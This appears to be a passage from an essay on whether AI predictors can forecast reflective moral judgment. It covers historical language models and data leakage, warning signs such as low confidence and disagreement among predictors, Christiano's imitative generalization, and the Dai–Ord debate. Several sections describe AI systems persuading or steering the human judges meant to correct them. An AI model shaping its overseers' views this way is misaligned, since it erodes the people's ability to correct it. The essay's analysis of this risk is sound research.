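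The "later values" in this benchmark are also language models' answers, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. All 18 started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned a small version of GPT-4o on passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 to see how much modern influence remained. A program that estimates when a text was written gave the model's output much the same dates as real prose from those years. Expert readers were better at telling the two apart. Asked to find the real passage among four, they chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

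If something similar happened in *ProgressGym*, the models for the fifteenth and twentieth centuries would share many assumptions. The centuries would look more alike than they were, which would favor an algorithm that simply follows the current century.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then measured how probable the model rated short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. On average, it assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

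Some later material got in anyway. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the released version has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through a modern introduction to an old book or a misdated catalog entry. Modern models also helped turn talkie into a conversation partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations. After the grading stage, the smaller version started answering in listicles.

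In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) checked several historical models for leaks of later information by asking about events before and after each model's cutoff. The conversational version of one model, talkie, correctly explained and dated 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the later ones. Even when the date didn't have to be right, it correctly explained only 0.9% of the later events.

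Those rates are low, but even a small leak can ruin a moral test. Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913, yet one of its answers contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to library catalogs, which can date every volume of a journal to the year the series began. They warn that later social values may also have leaked in, and these are harder to detect than facts. If a model with a 1913 cutoff produces objections to racial segregation, it may have learned them from critics of the time or from a volume printed in 1965.

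Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, collected moral verdicts from the model talkie. They wanted to know whether talking to it would change how people today see the past, so they needed its answers to questions that people in both periods could have understood. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Talkie's completions described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful". Its answers were the opposite of those from GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, on ten of the twelve questions, though Yakura and colleagues had picked contested subjects.

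Eight of the questions came from old Gallup polls, and talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Coin tosses would do at least as well 36% of the time. The result is hard to interpret because the polls date from 1936 to 1969, and opinion may have changed between 1930 and when they were taken. The comparison also measures how well talkie reproduces the opinions of roughly its own time. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether talkie, or any similar model, can predict how moral opinion changed after its cutoff.

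### How to test a moral forecast

Such a test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could choose 100 practices that people in 1930 would have understood and that later pollsters asked about. For each practice, they would have talkie estimate what most people thought in 1930 and would think in 1980. They would fix the questions and the scoring in advance, since anyone choosing them today knows how opinions changed.

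Overall accuracy would be a poor measure. Suppose the majority reversed on 20 of the 100 practices.

| Forecast | Reversals it predicts correctly | Reversals it predicts that did not happen | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 of 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 20 reversals picked at random | 4 of 20, on average | 16 | 68% |
| 20 reversals picked with some skill | 12 of 20 | 8 | 84% |

The skilled forecast correctly predicts most of the reversals but is only four points more accurate overall than a forecast of no change. Researchers should therefore report the results for reversals separately.

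Even then, 100 practices would provide fewer than 100 independent tests, because opinions on premarital sex, contraception and divorce tend to change together. A single guess about the direction of change could get many answers right. Models with different cutoffs would help, and Luo and colleagues mention one such family, Ranke-4B, whose training text ends at various dates between 1913 and 1946. A method that predicted the next few decades well from several starting dates would deserve more trust than one that worked only from 1930.

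Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern web text. The twin could take the same test under instructions to answer as if it were 1930. Because it has learned about the later changes, its score would indicate how well a model with severe leakage can do. If talkie did equally well, researchers should look for leaks before concluding that it predicted the changes.

As with Trott's proposal, a text model asked about 1980 might write fiction. Luo and colleagues suggest showing historical models "future" events and seeing how they react. A moral version of this test could give talkie an argument or a medical finding that became public after 1930, and ask how people of its time would judge smoking near a child once they accepted that argument or finding. This is closer to predicting reflective endorsement, because it separates predicting the new information from predicting how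 people would respond to it.

### How later opinion differs from reflective opinion

Suppose half of a country's adults are old and half are young, and 20% of the old and 60% of the young approve of some practice, so 40% approve overall. Thirty years later, the old people have died, the young have grown old without changing their minds, and 60% of the new young adults approve. Approval has risen from 40% to 60% without anyone reflecting on the practice. The later polls reflect a change in the population, not what the same people would think after long reflection.

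Judgments can also change because circumstances do. In 1936, when Gallup asked whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her, the United States was in a depression and jobs were scarce. Someone who disapproved then and approved in 1960 might have applied the same principle both times, that a job should go to the family that needs it most. Their answer would then have changed because jobs were easier to find, not because reflection had corrected a mistake.

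Power may also affect later judgments. Ramezani and colleagues found that the losing side in a war had a more negative moral polarity in American texts than the winning side. This may be because people write harshly about defeated enemies, which seems at least as likely as the worse side tending to lose. Fashion can shift moral attention over shorter periods. In *The New York Times*, political topics had more moral relevance in the year of a presidential election and less afterwards. In future, AI systems may also influence the people who later judge them.

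Written records leave out many of the people whose judgments mattered. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and most people alive in 1850 never published a book. Enslaved people could see what was wrong with slavery without a century of reflection. If a model trained on these books fails to predict abolition, it may have extrapolated badly, or its training text may lack the judgments that would have helped.

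If talkie nevertheless predicted most of the reversals after 1930, and researchers could rule out leaks, that would show that writings from a time when most people held one view can contain enough information to predict that they would come to hold another. It would also count against the worry that a model trained on present judgments can only return present opinion. But a model might succeed because it predicts demographic trends or fashion well. Researchers could check this by sorting the reversals by likely cause. Success would be more encouraging where people changed their minds because of arguments than where a war or a new invention had changed their situation.

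A failure would be harder to interpret. Talkie is weaker than its modern twin, partly because scanning errors garble much of its training text, and with five matches out of eight, it is unclear whether it can reproduce even the opinions of its own time. Some of the changes in opinion may also have depended on accidents that no model could foresee. A failure would be most worrying if a capable model described the opinions of 1930 accurately and its training text included the arguments that later persuaded people, but it still did not predict that those arguments would persuade them.

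A forecast that doesn't match later opinion might still be right about what people would think after long reflection. If a model trained on text from before 1890 had predicted that people would reject forced sterilization, it would have looked wrong in 1927, when the US Supreme Court upheld the practice, and right in 1980. Its score depends on which year the researchers choose, and they can't use a poll to determine which year's opinion is closer to what people would endorse after long reflection.

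## Detecting the failure and collecting new human judgments

Even if developers can't compare a predictor's answers with what people would think after long reflection, they can try to detect when the predictor is likely to be wrong and ask people about those cases. Three warning signs require no new labels: the predictor has low confidence in its answer, several predictors give different answers, or features that used to occur together stop doing so, as happens when a concept splinters.

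### Low confidence

A language model's confidence can help show when its answer is likely to be wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o answered 63.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly and was less confident on the ones it got wrong. When it could decline to answer, its confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it declined as the other factors measured, such as question difficulty. Confidence can remain informative after further training. The method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) kept a small Llama model's confidence reasonably well matched to its accuracy on three sets of questions outside its training data.

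Results for reward models are more mixed. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that none is consistently best. The choice of base language model mattered more than the estimation method, and the researchers suspect that larger models gained less than expected because they were more overconfident. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) examines a model that scores each step of a solution. Its scores were unreliable on new problems, and even less reliable on problems unlike its training data.

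A model can be highly confident about a case unlike those it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Shown an airplane, it may confidently answer "dog", because its confidence measures only how much the picture favors one answer over the other. They found the same problem in a language model that judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from a second dataset and more than 92% from a third.

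Ordinary cases can also produce low confidence. Image classifiers often have low confidence on photographs that contain several objects, though such photographs are common in their training data. A moral predictor would probably have low confidence about abortion, because people's labels conflict, but might assign 99% probability to the judgment that an operator may delete a redundant copy of Mira. A developer who referred only low-confidence cases to people would then ask them about abortion, which they have debated for decades, and rely on the predictor for the deletion question, which nobody has faced before.

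Adding "unfamiliar" as an answer helps only if the developer can guess what the unfamiliar cases will look like. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It labeled bottles and cans as "something else", but not hamsters or mice.

### Disagreement among predictors

Suppose a developer trains ten copies of the simple predictor that scores killings by body, memory and irreversibility. If all ten copies start with their weights at zero, they agree exactly about Mira. If they start with random weights, they disagree. Their verdicts on Mira have a spread of about 0.08 when the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 2.4 when it is 3. The labels are equally uninformative about Mira in both cases, so the difference in spread comes from the developer's choice of starting weights.

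Reward models vary more when they differ in pretraining than when they differ only in fine-tuning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Berant and colleagues (2023) found that groups of reward models with different pretraining generalized better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model. However, a system trained against either kind of group could still exploit errors that all the members shared.

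Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily avoid shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that is typical among human forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that the errors of nine model judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

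$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

With the same correlation, a million judges would still be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more strongly correlated.

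A developer can detect some shared errors by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of asking whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the developer can detect it without knowing which claim is true. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and look like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to identify shared errors among the claims that two models accept. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

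Agreement between predictors is even less informative about verdicts that people would reverse after reflection. Suppose two predictors each miss 2% of present verdicts, independently of each other, and reflection would reverse 15% of verdicts. The predictors agree in 96% of situations, and in 15% of those, both are wrong about the verdict people would reach after reflection. Sending every disagreement to a human judge would cover only about 12% of the situations where the first predictor is wrong about that verdict.

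### Features that come apart

An alarm for splintering would go off when a regularity in the training data stopped holding. In the medical records of 1940, a patient's heart almost never kept beating for long after the brain had permanently stopped working. If a program had learned this, the first patient whose heart was kept beating by a ventilator after the brain had stopped would have set off the alarm, even if the predictor confidently answered "alive". The alarm could also show doctors what was unusual about the patient, which a low confidence score does not.

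This works only if the records include both features, and records from 1900 didn't include brain activity. The alarm may also go off too often. Suppose a program monitors 5,000 pairs of features that nearly always occur together, and in one of every 10,000 ordinary cases, one feature of a given pair appears without the other by chance. If these events are independent across pairs, about 39% of ordinary cases will set off at least one alarm. A developer could monitor fewer pairs, but would have to know in advance which ones matter morally.

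### Ordinary cases with a new right answer

None of these signs would appear if people came to reject revenge after a long argument, because the descriptions of revenge would not change. The predictor's confidence, its agreement with other predictors and the features of the case would therefore stay the same.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this with 1.37 million loans. Four monitors tracked changes in borrowers' characteristics or in a credit model's scores and confidence. They could detect changes he made to the borrowers' characteristics, but their readings stayed exactly the same when he altered only which loans counted as bad. This was inevitable because the monitors never use those labels, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the same limit in general terms. But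 a bank eventually finds out who repaid and can correct its model.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled cases. If a model is right on 98% of held-out cases, the method finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 98% of them. If the model exceeds that level on only 90% of new cases, the method estimates 90% accuracy. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on many collections of images and text. But if people reconsider the same situations and reverse 15% of their verdicts, the model's confidence in each situation doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 98% while the real accuracy falls to about 84%. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem without assumptions strong enough to determine the new labelling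 rule.

| Warning sign | Deleting one of Mira's copies | Revenge, after an argument that would change people's minds |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Perhaps | No |
| Disagreement among predictors | Perhaps, if they learned different rules | No |
| Features coming apart | Yes, if the description includes them | No |
| New human judgments | Yes | Yes, if the judges have heard and tested the argument |

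### Asking people about the new cases

In 2020, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", later known as imitative generalization. It uses new human judgments so that a neural network never has to extend old judgments to new kinds of cases by itself. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes the method in detail.

In the simplest version, a developer has a set of labeled old cases, $D$, and a set of unlabeled new cases, $D^*$. People study the old cases and then judge a random sample of the new ones. A network learns from these judgments and predicts what people would say about the rest of $D^*$. If there are a million new cases, people might judge 10,000. The network still has to generalize, but only to cases drawn from the same pool as those it learned from. The developer can hold back 1,000 of the human judgments from training to test the network. If the network matches 90% of those, it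 probably matches between 88% and 92% of the judgments people would give on the remaining cases.

If $D$ contains billions of examples, nobody can study it all. Christiano's solution is a set of background notes, $Z$, that contains the lessons of the old data in a form people can use. The developer finds and uses the notes in four steps:

1. People rate how plausible various candidate notes are before seeing the data, and a model learns to predict their ratings.
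2. People take a candidate set of notes as true and say how likely each possible label is for a case. A second model learns to predict these answers.
3. A program searches for the notes with the highest value of

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z).$$

4. People use the best notes to judge a random sample of $D^*$, and a network learns to predict their judgments on the rest.

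The first term is high for notes that people find plausible, and the second for notes that would have led people to the right labels in the old data. In step 2, a person only has to consider one case at a time.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrates it with dog breeds. Every husky in the old photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new ones are on grass. An ordinary network may learn to identify huskies by the many white pixels in the bottom half of the picture, since this rule fits the labels as well as any other. Notes containing that rule would score badly in step 1, because people know that breeds don't depend on the ground. Notes describing a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf would score much better. A person with those notes can recognize a husky on grass, and the final network learns from that person's answers.

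The prior determines the choice between notes that fit the data about equally well, but enough data can outweigh it. Suppose people think the fluffy-dog notes are 1,000 times as plausible as the snow notes, which gives the fluffy-dog notes a lead of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. Ten labels that are each twice as likely under the snow notes would cancel that lead, because $10 \log 2$ is also about 6.9.

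For moral judgments, the old labels fit both the rule that killing is wrong because a body stops and the rule that it is wrong because a life's memories end. People's sense of which rule is more plausible would therefore determine the notes, and through them the verdict on Mira. That seems much better than letting the verdict depend on how a network happened to be initialized. However, the method treats the labels in $D$ as correct, which makes sense for dog breeds but not for moral judgments that people would take back after reflection. If $D$ contained a million such judgments approving of revenge, the search would reject notes explaining why revenge is wrong, however wise, because they would fit those labels badly.

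### Limits of learning from a sample

A random sample shows only how good the network's answers are on average. Suppose people judge a random sample of 10,000 cases, the network then judges 100,000 more, and it makes a catastrophic mistake in one case per 100,000 on average. There is about a 10% chance that the sample includes such a case, and about a 63% chance that the other 100,000 include at least one. Christiano accepts that rare failures need a separate solution, but argues that without judgments on the new cases, a developer would not know what good behavior looks like there.

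The sample also has to come from the cases the network will judge. If a planner searches for the highest-scoring plan, that plan is not a random draw from $D^*$, so the network is extrapolating again. The developer would have to keep asking people about the plans the search finds, as Ross and colleagues did when they had experts correct a driving program in the situations it got into.

Nobody has shown how to search for $Z$ on a large problem. A program can't improve a text through many small adjustments, as it can a network's weights. The notes might also have to be enormous, and people are bad at judging the probability of even a few claims together. Christiano suggested having other models summarize the notes or debate what they imply, so that a person reads only small pieces. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he later came to think that the notes would have to resemble the structure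 of the ordinary network, and Barnes said that researchers did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". If the notes do have to resemble the network, the method depends on people learning to understand what happens inside a neural network, which is a separate unsolved problem.

Even if the search worked, the new labels would record what people endorse now, with whatever time and help they have. They can still be much better than a crowdworker's first reaction. If each judge spends a full week on one case, 1,000 judgments take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work, which a large company could easily pay for. For many questions, going from ten seconds of thought to a week may be most of what matters. But a week would not be enough to find an objection that takes people 2,000 hours on average.

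### Keeping the predictor provisional

A developer could keep collecting labels as people's views develop, rather than trying to predict their final views in advance. For example, most countries eventually came to count brain death as death. To give that answer in 1940, a predictor of whether a patient was dead would have had to predict ventilators, transplants and the Harvard committee that proposed the new definition. A predictor updated with new judgments every few years could have learned the definition in the 1970s. It wouldn't have needed to predict where reflection would lead, provided it didn't stop people from reflecting.

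This helps only with decisions that people can still change. An operator who doesn't know whether deleting one of Mira's copies is wrong can save that copy to disk instead, which takes some storage. The operator can then delete the file if people later decide that deletion is harmless, or restart her if they decide that it is terrible. Saving her still has risks, since she may lose years with people she loves, but it leaves more room for correction than deleting her.

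A simple calculation shows when to wait for people to reflect before doing something irreversible. Suppose the act is worth 1 if they would endorse it after reflection and −1 if they wouldn't, and there is an 80% chance that they would. Acting now is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Finding out first, and acting only if they would endorse it, is worth 0.8 minus the harm from the delay. So waiting is better if that harm is less than 0.2. If a mistake would be ten times as bad, acting now is worth −1.2, and waiting is better than acting now or giving up as long as the harm from the delay is less than 0.8. But if further thought would not settle the question, waiting does harm and brings no benefit.

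### Judges who have listened to the predictor

Repeated labelling works best if the judges think for themselves, but people who use a predictor every day may come to rely on it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. Some participants answered in a group with six actors posing as participants, four of whom spoke before them. The actors all gave answers that went against common moral opinion. Other participants heard similar answers from recordings they believed were an AI. Recorded answers that included a sentence or two of philosophical justification influenced people about as much as the actors did, while those without it had less influence. Most people would want a predictor to explain its verdicts, but doing so may give it more influence on the people who are supposed to check it.

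People may not notice this influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the 53 participants talked to one chatbot that was trying to change their judgments and another that was not, and rated the two about equally convincing. The persuasive chatbot moved their ratings of mild wrongs from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale of immorality. The study was small and its chatbot was instructed to persuade, so an honest predictor might have less effect. But the effect came from a single short conversation, and the paper cites an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week.

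Suppose a predictor estimates that 90% of people would approve of some practice, but only 30% would now approve if they thought for themselves. In each round of labelling, judges give the predictor's estimate four times as much weight as their own view. The developer retrains the predictor on their answers, while people's own view moves a tenth of the way towards the predictor's last estimate.

| Rounds of relabelling | Predictor's estimate | People's own view | Gap |
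|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

After ten rounds, the predictor and the people agree almost perfectly, so the predictor would do very well on every test. But they agree on about 0.5, when people would have stayed at 0.3 if they had never heard from the predictor. If the judges deferred in their answers but kept their own view, the predictor would eventually reach 0.3, though it would still be at 0.36 after ten rounds. Deference alone only slows correction, while a change in people's beliefs removes the evidence that the predictor needs correcting.

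*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and learn from what those people write. It reports that the diversity of what users expressed fell suddenly after new versions of GPT came out, and stayed lower. The drop is consistent with this loop, but it could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or different kinds of work.

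A developer can reduce the predictor's influence on judges by asking for their verdicts before showing them the predictor's, and by keeping some judges from seeing its verdicts at all. If the two groups' verdicts increasingly differ, the predictor may be responsible. Keeping a group free of its influence becomes harder as more people use AI, because judges who have never used the predictor still talk to people who have.

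### Whether people are fit to correct it

Continued correction also assumes that human reflection improves human judgment. Wei Dai questions this in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested a "long reflection", a period in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Dai objects that the name makes it sound as if people mainly need more time. He thinks they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realize it, they are easy to manipulate, and much of their moral behavior is a competition for status that discourages careful thought. He also thinks nobody understands philosophy well enough to know how to fix this. He has some hope, mainly because people have somehow made moral progress over a very long period anyway and might continue if nobody gains the power to stop them.

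If Dai is right, new labels collected every few years could record manipulation and fashion as faithfully as progress. His argument also applies to the careful judges who spend a week on each case, since they could become more confident in a bad theory.

Several people who replied to the essay disagreed about what needs to be fixed. One argued that technology explains moral progress, because it has made decent behavior easier and public cruelty more damaging to a person's reputation. That would explain why people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. On this view, progress could stop or reverse when the incentives change, and more reflection would make little difference. Another thought that most people may do useful things only because they want status, so removing that desire could do more harm than good. He thought the real obstacle was the inability to coordinate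 on a large scale. A third pointed out that people usually correct their mistakes with the help of others, who have different blind spots. This seems right, and it is a reason to collect judgments from many groups that have not all learned from the same AI.

Others doubted that people could make much progress by thinking without trying things. Someone may be sure they want to be a doctor, train for ten years, and then hate the work from the first month. Similarly, people may have to live with digital minds for a while before they can judge how to treat them. This is a better argument for taking small, reversible steps than for waiting.

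### The cost of waiting

Ord, who joined the discussion, accepts much of Dai's criticism and sees the two proposals as parts of the same process. He thinks the process should ideally take thousands of years. He estimates that humanity could take up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what the future could contain.

For people alive today, a thousand-year delay is the same as a refusal. About 60 million people die every year, so if a technology would prevent a tenth of those deaths, six million more people die each year without it. Waiting is irreversible for them too, because they can't get their lives back when the reflection ends, and they might reasonably object that nobody asked them whether to wait.

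Ord replies that the long reflection would postpone only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, while narrower and safer tools continued to improve. The case for postponing those steps then depends largely on how many of the six million lives the narrower tools could save. If they could save nearly all of them, the case is strong. If only superintelligence could save them, the delay would have to prevent a very large harm to be justified, and people would need some reason to think that their judgment would improve in the meantime.

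Postponing an irreversible decision also helps only if others postpone it too. If one developer waits and a less careful competitor makes the decision a month later, the first developer has had another month to reflect but no longer has any influence over the result. Some decisions can't be postponed at all. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it tonight, the staff have to choose tonight. They can record their reasons and change the rule for later patients, but they can't reverse the choice for the patient who went without.
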